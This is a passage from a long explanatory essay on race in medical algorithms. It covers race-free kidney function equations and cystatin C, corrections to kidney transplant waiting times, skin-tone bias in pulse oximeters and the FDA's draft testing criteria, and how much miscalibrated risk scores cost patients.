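The evidence for the muscle explanation is weak. Hsu and colleagues found that Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine in their blood than others of the same age, sex and measured GFR. Accounting for height, body composition and the amount of creatinine in the urine reduced the racial difference in GFR at a given creatinine level only from 12.8% to 8.7%. Replacing race with each person's share of African genetic ancestry gave equally accurate estimates, but it didn't explain the difference either.

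The pattern seen in American studies does not hold everywhere. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 721 healthy South Africans aged 20 to 30. The Black participants had slightly less creatinine in their blood than the white participants (0.72 against 0.76), although their kidneys cleared it at nearly the same rate. An American race factor would have made estimates worse there. Nobody has established what caused the American pattern that the factor described, which is a reason to look for a better blood test.

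### What cystatin C adds

Cystatin C is a small protein that nearly all cells make and the kidneys filter out. Its level doesn't depend on muscle or diet. Hsu and colleagues found that among people of the same age, sex and measured GFR, cystatin C levels differed by only 0.03% between Black and other participants. Their cystatin C equation, which had no race term, was about as accurate for Black participants as the creatinine equation that included race.

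Inker and colleagues found the same advantage in their larger sample.

| | Error, Black participants | Error, other participants | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cystatin C alone, no race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Both markers, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Both markers, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

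Using both markers works best because each has its own sources of error, which partly cancel out. The 2021 version is:

eGFR = 135 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−0.544) × min(C/0.8, 1)^(−0.323) × max(C/0.8, 1)^(−0.778) × 0.9961^age × 0.963 (if female)

C is cystatin C in milligrams per litre, κ is as before, and α is −0.219 for women and −0.144 for men. The man with a creatinine of 3.6 would have an eGFR of 21.5 if his cystatin C were 2.5, and 18.2 if it were 3.1. The cystatin C test can change his eGFR as much as the old race factor did, but the change is based on a measurement of his own blood.

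Smoking, inflammation, body fat, thyroid function and steroid drugs can all distort GFR estimates based on cystatin C, according to *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes a study of 1,200 people with tumours in which build mattered far more than race does in the studies above. In very thin patients, a creatinine equation overestimated GFR by 16.8 because they had little muscle, while a cystatin C equation overestimated it by only 1.4. In obese patients, the cystatin C equation was 6.9 too low, and an equation with both markers was 1.1 too low.

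There is also some evidence that cystatin C predicts patients' outcomes. In a study that followed 9,691 American adults, An and colleagues found that estimates using cystatin C improved predictions of who would die, whereas estimates from creatinine alone did not. Using the 2021 creatinine equation instead of the one with both creatinine and cystatin C put about a quarter of Black adults in a worse stage of kidney function, compared with 13% of others. The main obstacle to using cystatin C is practical, as Inker and colleagues noted in 2021 that few doctors used the test and called for faster and cheaper ways to run it.

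### Who gets a diagnosis

Inker and colleagues estimated how many diagnoses would change by applying each equation to data from a national health survey and scaling the results to the 2019 adult population.

| | Black adults with kidney disease | Other adults with kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 4.56 million (14.3%) | 25.17 million (11.7%) |
| 2009 equation, race factor deleted | 5.65 million (17.8%) | 25.17 million (11.7%) |
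| 2021 equation | 5.18 million (16.3%) | 22.02 million (10.3%) |
| 2021 equation with both markers | 4.42 million (13.9%) | 23.72 million (11.0%) |

Switching to the 2021 creatinine equation increases the number of Black adults diagnosed with kidney disease by about 620,000 and reduces the number of non-Black adults diagnosed by about 3.15 million. The number of non-Black adults with an eGFR below 30 falls by about a quarter, from 1.10 million to 0.81 million, though the survey included few such people.

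More diagnoses can help Black patients see a kidney specialist sooner and start treatment while it can still slow the disease, though some of these diagnoses will be wrong. For other patients, doctors may miss early disease or prescribe drugs that failing kidneys can't handle. The 2009 equation already served some of these patients badly. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* mentions preliminary research that found it significantly overestimated GFR in Indians. The 2021 equation gives them an even higher estimate.

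### Drugs, trials and donation

A lower eGFR helps patients who need a transplant but can hurt those who need certain drugs. In *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues (2025) studied 300 Black patients at a diabetes centre in Washington. The 2021 equation lowered their average eGFR from 81.8 to 75.0. The share whose kidneys were too weak for metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, rose from 8.02% to 8.36%, a difference of one patient. In a simulation of 10,000 similar patients, 117 lost access to dapagliflozin or finerenone. Both drugs slow kidney disease, so patients who lose access could need a transplant sooner.

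These losses are small because most of the patients had fairly healthy kidneys, with function well above the cut-offs. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues expect larger effects in sicker groups. They applied the cut-offs hypothetically and did not observe what doctors prescribed.

Cancer doctors often require a GFR of at least 60 before they give cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and many cancer trials exclude people with weak kidneys. Costa e Silva and colleagues give the example of a patient with bladder cancer who would be ruled out for cisplatin by the 2021 creatinine equation but allowed it by both the two-marker equation and a direct measurement. Because the creatinine equation tends to underestimate Black patients' GFR, this mistake is probably now more common among them. The opposite mistake, giving a toxic dose to someone whose kidneys are weaker than estimated, is probably now more common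 among everyone else.

People who offer to donate a kidney also need a high GFR. An estimate that is too low could deter a healthy Black volunteer at the first screening, and one that is too high could make donating look safer than it is for another volunteer. The effect on final decisions should be limited, because doctors are supposed to measure donors' GFR directly. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* states that an estimate cannot replace that measurement.

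### Europe's choice

European laboratories handled the same problem differently. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests in people with diabetes, the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients, who are a smaller share of the population in Europe. The federation also urges wider use of cystatin C.

The European rule deletes the race factor from the equation. This keeps estimates accurate for the majority but leaves all of the error with Black patients, an average of 7.1 mL/min/1.73 m² in Inker and colleagues' data. The American equation halves that error by making everyone else's estimates less accurate. If the American findings apply in Europe, the European rule is less accurate for Black patients than the American one, but the South African data suggest that they may not apply.

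*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation* (Huisman, Vosters and colleagues, 2026) compared all three versions in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Among residents of Ghanaian origin, 11.4% had kidney disease according to the 2009 equation with race, 12.6% according to the 2021 equation and 13.7% with the race factor deleted. Huisman and colleagues call the first two equations nearly interchangeable and recommend the 2021 one. But most of these diagnoses were based on protein in the urine, which the choice of equation doesn't affect. The number of Ghanaian residents with an eGFR below 60 more than doubled, from 32 to 67. The study didn't measure GFR directly, so it can't show which number is more accurate.

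A European research consortium has its own race-free equation, which uses data on Black people from France, Ivory Coast and Congo. In An and colleagues' American sample, its creatinine-based estimates of kidney function were on average 8 to 9 lower than those from the 2021 equation, for both Black and other adults. The choice between two race-free equations can therefore matter more to a patient than the choice between the 2009 and 2021 equations.

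### Giving waiting time back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list, barred equations that include race from 27 July 2022. The ban did not correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list, some of which had started late. From 5 January 2023, OPTN also required every kidney transplant programme to identify these patients and correct their records within a year. According to OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*, a candidate qualifies if they are registered as Black and the programme documents a date when their eGFR was above 20 with race in the equation but would have been 20 or less without it. The candidate's waiting time then runs from that date.

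A national study led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi examined 181,314 kidney transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had their waiting time corrected, gaining a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 7.0. It then declined slowly, in parallel with the rate for everyone else.

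A kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another, so the candidates who were overtaken must have waited longer. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, the gain for Black candidates would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for others. The study found no significant change for them, with a range from 1.8 fewer to 0.7 more. A growing supply might explain this, but it doesn't show that the correction did other candidates no harm. The study compares rates before and after a policy, so other changes in 2023 could also have contributed. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that longer-term outcomes still need study and that transplant centres vary in how consistently they have made the corrections.

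Many eligible patients received no correction to their waiting time. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates at the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Only 109 had their waiting time corrected, by an average of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 did not because the centre couldn't find old enough blood tests, and most of the rest had left the list, died or already received a kidney. Other centres have reported success rates of 26% and 54%. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, according to a study described by CU Anschutz. The rule helps people who had regular blood tests years ago, but it can't help those who first learned of their kidney disease in an emergency room, who probably had the worst care.

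The race factor also explains only part of the gap in transplants. In *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise*, a registry study of 98,561 candidates, 75.9% of white candidates received a kidney within five years of joining the list, compared with 58.1% of Black candidates, 58.1% of Hispanic candidates and 56.4% of Asian candidates. No equation had ever raised the eGFR of Hispanic or Asian candidates, so something other than the race factor must be lowering their transplant rates, and it may be lowering the rate for Black candidates too.

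### The lawsuit against the organ network

A proposed class action by patients accuses the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which has long administered the transplant list, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use a flawed race adjustment. In 2026 UNOS was asking the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS argued its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney function scores.

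If that is right, the network had set a threshold of 20 but let hospitals choose the formula, which determined the creatinine level at which a patient qualified. Hospitals still have some choice, since programmes may use any formula without a race variable, according to SRTR (2024), the national transplant registry. A 50-year-old man who isn't Black could still start his waiting time at a creatinine of 3.4 or 3.6, depending on which race-free equation his hospital uses.

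The evidence on accuracy also complicates the claim of harm. A Black patient with a creatinine of 3.6 clearly waited longer than a white patient with the same blood test, but it is less certain that he waited longer than a white patient with the same kidney function. If Hsu and colleagues' factor of 12.8% applied to the man in the example, his GFR would be about 20.9, close to both 21.5 and 19.7. The difference between those two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty about any individual. About one Black patient in eight has a 2021 estimate more than 30% away from the measured value, an error of more than 6 at a GFR of 20.

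### Changing the measurement or changing the rule

For the transplant list, following Vyas and colleagues' advice to put inequality first would mean a lower eGFR for Black patients. But laboratories report one eGFR, which doctors also use for drug doses and trials. Lowering it so that Black patients can join the transplant list sooner would also lower it for those who need cisplatin. Changing the transplant rule instead would affect only transplants.

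Deleting the race factor has the same effect on the waiting list as keeping the 2009 equation and letting Black patients qualify at an eGFR of 23.2 instead of 20, since 20 × 1.159 = 23.2. Anyone who openly proposed the higher threshold would have to justify it. They could argue that the old estimates were too high, which the measurements support only in part. They could also argue that Black patients need earlier access because they develop kidney failure at higher rates. If that argument about need is sound, the network could base the start of everyone's waiting time on their predicted risk of kidney failure. That rule would also help patients of other races whose disease is progressing quickly.

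The case for changing the measurement is mainly practical. Once a laboratory updates its software, every patient gets the new result, whereas the waiting-time corrections depended on staff searching through old records and often failed. Courts might also reject a threshold that openly depended on race. If doctors have only creatinine results, any race-free equation will have some error. The 2021 equation spreads that error fairly evenly and keeps the average error small in both groups. It is therefore a reasonable stopgap, especially for people who object to having their race in the formula at all, but a weak way to make the queue fairer.

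The waiting-time corrections come closer to the right approach. They changed priority for kidneys but not drug doses, the network's board voted on them publicly, and researchers could count who gained. The official rationale is that candidates should get the waiting time they would have built up under a race-neutral equation, which treats that equation as the true standard. A sounder justification is that hospitals required a higher creatinine level from Black patients because of an explanation about muscle that nobody had properly tested. For new patients near a threshold, cystatin C or a direct measurement would remove much of the dilemma, because doctors could then assess kidney function without using race and with little average error for Black patients.

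## Pulse oximeters and the accuracy standard that hid errors in darker skin

Pulse oximeters clip onto a finger and estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. Unlike the kidney equations whose racial adjustment doctors argued about removing, they generally have no adjustment for race or skin tone, and many overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Manufacturers fitted a single scale mostly to light-skinned volunteers, and regulators judged the devices by a measure that hardly changes when readings differ between groups. No fairness constraint caused this error, but some of the proposed remedies are fairness constraints, and they could shift errors onto other patients or make oximeters harder to get.

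Oxygen saturation is the share of haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, that has oxygen bound to it. Measuring it directly (SaO2) requires blood from an artery, which is often painful to draw and shows the level at only one moment. A pulse oximeter estimates it (SpO2), and doctors often have only this estimate. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein et al., 2025) cites a study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had an arterial test. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, covers home oxygen for patients with a saturation below 88% and accepts an oximeter reading as proof.

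### From light to a reading

An oximeter shines red light, with a wavelength of about 660 nanometres, and infrared light, usually about 940, into the finger and measures how much comes back out. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the light dims slightly and recovers. The device compares the size of this pulse in the two colours:

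R = (red pulse ÷ average red light) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ average infrared light)

R rises as oxygen falls. To turn R into a saturation, manufacturers test healthy volunteers who breathe air with more and more nitrogen, which lowers their oxygen in steps. At each step, researchers record R and draw arterial blood. They then fit one curve to everybody's results, which in its simplest form is a straight line:

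SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R

*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) reports that people with light skin usually make up about 85% of these volunteers.

Melanin, the pigment in skin, can make the reading too high because oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), whose light covers a band more than 20 nanometres wide. If each lamp emitted a single wavelength, dividing by the average light would cancel out melanin's effect, because melanin absorbs light but doesn't pulse. Within the band, though, melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of that light, which makes R too low and the reading too high. For example, if C1 is 110 and C2 is 25, a patient with an R of 0.8 gets a reading of 90%. If melanin lowers R to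 0.72, the same patient gets 92%.

In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) imitated melanin with a nail polish that also absorbs short wavelengths most. The polish lengthened the average wavelength of the red light by about 7 nanometres, and a standard oximeter on an artificial finger then read too high, especially at low blood oxygen levels. Putcha and colleagues found that, in pigs with patches of dark and light skin, the red signal responded less to changes in oxygen under dark skin than under light skin.

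These experiments support the explanation but do not settle it. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reproduces much of a JAMA article by the anaesthetist Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who write that there is still no consensus on how skin affects oximeters or why pigment seems to affect only some models.

### Hidden low oxygen

Researchers had described the problem by 1987, but it got little public attention until Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in American hospital patients. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range doctors often find reassuring, arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) was actually below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The same reading was therefore about three times as likely to miss low oxygen in a Black patient, which is a failure of calibration.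 According to Pologe and colleagues, the article prompted a flurry of further research.

Most of the studies that followed used recorded race or a colour chart instead of measuring skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) did measure it in the EXAKT study, reported in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five cheap fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to Covid-19 patients for use at home. The health service told those patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less.

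The researchers recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including many people with darker skin. Just before each routine arterial test, staff put two of the models on the patient's fingers and recorded the readings. This produced 11,018 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2. A handheld instrument measured skin colour on the back of each patient's hand. The main comparison is between a typical patient with dark skin and one with light skin.

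At the same SaO2, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin, depending on the model. Because of this small difference, the oximeters missed low oxygen much more often in these patients, who would then be less likely to get help. Martin and colleagues counted a case as missed if SaO2 was 92% or less but the oximeter showed more than 94%. Across the five models, the share of low-oxygen cases missed ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The gap within a model was between 5.3 and 35.3 percentage points.

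False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin. All five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so a slightly higher reading could be more accurate in a patient with plenty of oxygen. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple claim that oximeters work worse in darker skin. But whatever the cut-off, the models tended to be worse at telling low from adequate oxygen in darker skin, so a shift in the readings alone doesn't fully explain the differences.

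Intensive care patients often have poor circulation, which increases the effect of skin tone, so the gaps may be smaller among people at home. Only 16% of the arterial measurements showed an oxygen saturation of 92% or less. Hospital oximeters may also perform differently from these cheap ones.

The study also doesn't show that anyone was harmed, because doctors relied on separate monitors. Evidence about harm comes mostly from hospital records. Pologe and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 87,000 patients in which Black patients were more likely than White patients to have low oxygen that the oximeter missed, and also more likely to die in hospital. Other studies link overestimated oxygen readings to delayed Covid-19 treatment and less supplemental oxygen. These links are plausible, but patients with misleading readings may also have been sicker for other reasons, so nobody can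 calculate from these studies how many deaths the errors caused.

### Why the average-error measure barely registered the gap

Regulators and manufacturers judge an oximeter mainly by its root mean square error, known as Arms. It combines the average error with the scatter, which is the standard deviation of the errors:

Arms = √(average error² + scatter²)

The usual limit on Arms, the root-mean-square error of an oximeter's readings, is 3 percentage points. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in Arms across skin tones, even though the share of missed cases of low blood oxygen differed greatly.

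One reason is that squaring an error removes its direction, so Arms doesn't show whether an oximeter tends to read too high or too low. Suppose an oximeter reads 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 points too high on dark skin, with a scatter of 2 points on both. Its Arms is √(0.75² + 2²) = 2.1 for each group, well within the limit. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve and patients seek help at a reading of 94% or less. When the true saturation is 92%, the oximeter gives a falsely reassuring reading 8% of the time on light skin and 27% of the time on dark skin. When it is 96%, the oximeter gives a false alarm 27% of the time on light skin and 8% on dark skin.

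Scatter also tends to contribute much more to Arms than the average error does. Benner and colleagues use pooled results from recent studies, in which oximeters overestimated Black patients' saturation by 1.16 points on average, with a scatter of 4.48. Those figures give an Arms of 4.6. A manufacturer that eliminated the average overestimate would reduce it only to 4.5.

The choice of volunteers also hid the problem. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommended testing an oximeter on at least 10 healthy people. At least two of them, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented", a term the agency left open to interpretation. Suppose the Arms is 2 for eight light-skinned volunteers and 4 for two dark-skinned ones. The overall Arms is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 4²) ≈ 2.5, so the device passes, although it would fail on dark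 skin alone. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* quotes the agency acknowledging that it did not recommend studies large enough to detect differences between groups.

Many devices could not meet even this standard. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* reports tests of popular models on 34 healthy volunteers. Five of the 11 had an Arms above 3, and nine performed worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

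### When doctors count falls in oxygen

The error can affect measured changes in oxygen as well as single readings, as in tests for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if an oximeter records a fall in saturation of at least 4%. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a November study by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues, who used airflow to identify disturbances in two large American groups. The share of these disturbances that met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower for Black than for White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other.

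Scoring the disturbances by heart rate instead of oxygen produced no comparable difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants in both groups, while the oxygen scores were not significantly associated with either. This suggests that the oxygen criterion missed disturbances that mattered for health. But Azarbarzin and colleagues compared the oximeter with airflow and heart rate, not with arterial blood, so a real difference in how far oxygen fell could explain part of the gap.

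An oximeter that reads too high understates a fall in oxygen only if its error grows as oxygen drops, as it did in the nail polish experiment. If it always read two points too high, a four-point fall would still look like four points. But suppose it reads 0.5 points too high at a saturation of 96% and 1.5 points too high at 92%. When saturation falls those four points, the reading falls only three, from 96.5% to 93.5%, and the clinic doesn't count the disturbance. Martin and colleagues give doctors the common advice to rely more on trends than on single readings, especially for patients with darker skin, but the trend may also understate how quickly such a patient is getting worse.

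### Correcting the readings

Benner and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, fitting the curve to more volunteers with dark skin, would only change who gets the wrong reading. A curve fitted mostly to people with dark skin would give everyone lower readings. Doctors would miss fewer cases in patients with dark skin but see more false alarms in patients with light skin, which can lead to unnecessary oxygen and other treatment. As with the race-free kidney equation, a single curve can shift error between groups but can't remove the gap between them.

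A manufacturer could instead subtract a fixed amount from Black patients' readings. In the pooled data that Benner and colleagues use, the average overestimate is 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients. They calculate that at a reading of 94%, a Black patient has a 14% chance of an SaO2 below 88%, compared with 7% for a White patient. By the same method, subtracting the 0.72-point difference would lower the Black patient's risk to about 11%, closing only about half of the gap, because Black patients' readings also have more scatter. Lowering the risk to 7% would require subtracting about 1.7 points, which would make Black patients' readings too low on average and cause more false alarms.

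Race is also a poor guide to how much melanin is in a finger. A light-skinned Black patient could get a correction for an error the device didn't make, and a dark-skinned Indian patient would get no correction. Azarbarzin and colleagues reject using different diagnostic thresholds for different races and ask for accurate measurements instead.

**Measured skin tone.** Measuring the skin itself avoids the use of race. Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, simulated how light travels through skin and added melanin to the usual formula:

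SpO2 = a × R² + (b + c₁ × m²) × R + c

Here m is the share of the outer layer of skin that is melanin, and the other letters are constants fitted to the simulation. Because c₁ is negative, more melanin lowers the reading. The correction reduced the largest error from 47% to 3%. The 47% error is far larger than the errors doctors see in patients, partly because the simulation included very dark skin and saturations down to 50%, so the formula needs testing on people.

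Chan and colleagues calculate that a device would have to estimate melanin to within 5%. An overestimate would cause false alarms, and an underestimate could lead doctors to miss low oxygen. That accuracy may be hard to reach because, in people with dark skin, the finger is often much darker just below the nail than under it, so moving the sensor slightly changes how much melanin the light crosses. Colour charts are even less reliable. In the test of 11 fingertip models, a common chart often led researchers to class people as dark-skinned when an instrument did not. Chan and colleagues also cite an earlier correction based on measured skin colour that reduced errors for people with darker skin but increased them for others.

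### Changing the threshold

Doctors could leave the readings uncorrected and change the reading at which they act. The table continues the example of the oximeter that reads 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 points too high on dark skin. It shows missed cases among patients with a true saturation of 92% and false alarms among patients with a true saturation of 96%.

| Patients seek help at | Light skin: missed | Light skin: false alarms | Dark skin: missed | Dark skin: false alarms |
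|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% or less | 8% | 27% | 27% | 8% |
| 95.5% or less | 2% | 55% | 8% | 27% |
| 94% for light skin, 95.5% for dark skin | 8% | 27% | 8% | 27% |

Raising the threshold for everyone would protect patients with dark skin, but more than half of the light-skinned patients with a saturation of 96% would seek help they probably don't need. This could be the right choice if a missed case is much worse than a wasted visit, but that would also be a reason to raise the threshold for an unbiased device.

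Using two thresholds would hold both groups to the same standard of actual oxygen, even though it looks like a double standard. With one threshold, dark-skinned patients have to be sicker before they get help, much as Asian patients faced a stricter standard when a single nominal threshold was used with the diabetes model without race. The case for one threshold assumes that a score means the same thing for everyone, and that assumption is false for these readings.

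In practice, nobody could set the second threshold reliably. The right adjustment depends on the model, the patient's skin tone and the patient's true saturation, which the doctor is trying to measure. An adjustment of 1.5 points would be too large for a model with a gap of 0.6 points and would cause needless alarms in patients with dark skin. Martin and colleagues conclude that their findings can't support one set of clinical rules for all oximeters.

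### Using a different light source

A laser emits almost a single wavelength, so melanin can barely change the colour of its light. Pologe and colleagues compared a laser prototype with two LED oximeters on nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| | Dark skin | Light skin |
|---|---|---|
| Masimo LED oximeter | 3.07 too high | 2.27 too high |
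| Medtronic LED oximeter | 3.25 too high | 1.03 too high |
| Laser prototype | 0.26 too high | 0.01 too low |

The laser nearly eliminated the difference without making readings worse for people with light skin. If this holds up, better light would reduce missed cases without a matching rise in false alarms, which no adjustment to the existing readings can do. Benner and colleagues estimate that single-wavelength light would cut the overall risk of hidden low oxygen from 5.4% to 0.9% for Black patients and from 2.6% to 0.9% for White patients.

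Both results are early. Four of the five researchers on the laser study worked for the company that owns the prototype, and they excluded measurements taken when blood flow in the finger was weak, a condition in which oximeters often perform poorly. Benner and colleagues calculated their result without testing a device. They drew a straight line through the average errors for White and Black patients, extended it to skin with no melanin, and did the same for the scatter of the errors. This assumes that melanin explains the whole difference between the groups, so the estimate is probably optimistic. Lasers would also need to be checked to make sure they don't overheat the skin. If they made oximeters much more expensive, some patients could end up without one.

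### The FDA's draft criteria

In January 2025 the FDA proposed replacing its 2013 recommendations. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) asks manufacturers to test each new device on at least 150 healthy volunteers and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. Volunteers would fall into three groups on the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones, with at least a quarter of them in each group. A device would have to meet three criteria:

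- Its Arms is below 3 points.
- The average error differs between any two skin-tone groups by less than 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.
- The same limits apply across a 100-degree range of skin colour as measured by an instrument, which covers most of the distance from very light to very dark skin.

The limits on differences between groups are a fairness constraint that is hard to satisfy by levelling down. Shifting the whole curve changes everyone's readings by the same amount, so the gap remains. Adding random error doesn't help either, because the limits apply to average errors. A manufacturer whose device has a large gap would have to improve the light source or the signal processing.

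Martin and colleagues object that the limit is too loose. A gap of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they found in the five home models, and gaps of that size came with large differences in missed cases. The draft is somewhat stricter than this suggests, because manufacturers would have to show with statistical confidence that the gap is below the limit. A device with a true gap of 1.5 points would almost always fail, but one with a gap of 1 point could pass. If the imaginary oximeter read half a point too low on light skin and half a point too high on dark skin, it would still miss 11% of light-skinned patients with a saturation of 92% and 23% of dark-skinned ones. A limit on missed cases at the thresholds doctors use would address the danger more directly, but it would require many more measurements near those thresholds.

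Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a significant improvement but warn that it could backfire. Few laboratories can run studies with 150 volunteers, so perhaps only one or two manufacturers could run them soon. These companies might test new models instead of old ones and push hospitals into expensive upgrades. Doctors might trust newly cleared devices too much. Higher prices or fewer devices could also make patients less safe, including patients with dark skin, for whom a biased oximeter may be better than none. Lipnick and colleagues would let manufacturers justify smaller studies. The draft mentions designs that adjust the number of volunteers as results come in, and Lipnick and colleagues want it to set a minimum size for these studies.

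They also doubt that the tests would show how devices work on patients. Manufacturers may still warm volunteers' hands to improve blood flow, which might hide differences between skin tones. A quarter of the volunteers must be in the darkest group on the chart, but only half of that group must have very dark skin when measured by an instrument. A study of 150 people could therefore qualify with about 19 such volunteers, or 12.5%.

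The final version would not be legally binding. KTVZ reports that a study in JAMA found low uptake of the 2013 advice on including people with dark skin. The study's lead author, Kadija Ferryman, said in a press release quoted by Sleep Review that the findings show the limits of relying on voluntary guidance alone. Companies now advertise performance across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an Arms of 1.6 across diverse skin tones for a sensor cleared in July. This is well below the limit of 3, but it can't alone rule out a gap between skin tones. An oximeter with an Arms of 1.6 in both groups could still read 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 points too high on dark skin.

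The FDA has not finished the new guidance. In October, the agency made it a second-tier priority, on a list of documents it will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Until the FDA replaces it, the 2013 guidance stays in place, and a manufacturer can follow it by testing a new oximeter on ten people, two of them with dark skin.

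## How much a miscalibrated score costs patients

A pulse oximeter that misses low oxygen can delay urgent treatment. Most risk scores inform less urgent decisions, such as whether to start a drug or book a scan, and an error of a point or two may not change what the doctor recommends. In the diabetes example, leaving out race made the scores clearly worse but made patients only slightly worse off. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*.

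### Averaging race out of three models

Coots and colleagues started with three models that use race and that American guidelines or agencies recommend. The pooled cohort equations estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The other two models estimate the risk of breast cancer and of lung cancer, respectively, within five years. The researchers applied the first two models to a national health survey and the lung cancer model to about 54,000 people in a screening trial. About 90% of the trial's participants were White, so the researchers reweighted the trial data to match the American population.

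They then removed race by averaging risk across racial groups as Manski describes, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other characteristics. Without race, the models underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of both cancers and Hispanic patients' risk of lung cancer. Estimates for White patients hardly changed.

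Coots and colleagues measured the loss from these errors by calculating net benefit, as in the hospital example. They set the benefit of a correct treatment or scan at 1, so the downside of each treatment or scan equals the decision threshold t, and treating a patient with risk r gains r − t. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 people.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
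| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Same recommendation with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the race-unaware model | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from using race | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
| Group that gained most from using race | Black | Asian | Hispanic |

Using race raised the models' net benefit by about 0.5% for heart disease, 4% for breast cancer and 1% for lung cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from any of the three models.

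### Why errors near the threshold cost little

At the treatment threshold, here 7.5%, a patient should expect to do equally well with or without treatment. If a patient with a real heart risk of 8.5% gets a score of 7% and therefore no statin, the loss is 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01, or a hundredth of the benefit of a correct treatment.

The table implies that most of the changed decisions were of this kind. For heart disease, 2% of recommendations changed, so about 200 people in every 10,000 shared a gain of 2.0 units, or 0.01 each. Their risks were therefore one percentage point from the threshold on average. The average distance was about 0.35 percentage points for lung cancer and 0.16 for breast cancer.

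The loss also shrinks faster than the error. Suppose a score is too low by an amount e for everyone in a group, and a share f of the group falls within each percentage point of risk. The people who wrongly go untreated are those whose real risk is between t and t + e. They lose e ÷ 2 on average, so

total loss = (f × e) × (e ÷ 2)

where e is in percentage points. If f is 5% and the score is two points too low, 10% of the group miss a worthwhile treatment and lose 0.01 each, or 10 units per 10,000 people. If the score is one point too low, the loss is 2.5 units. Halving the error cuts the loss by three quarters. The same arithmetic makes large errors expensive, and a score that was ten points too low would cost 250 units.

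### When there isn't enough treatment for everyone

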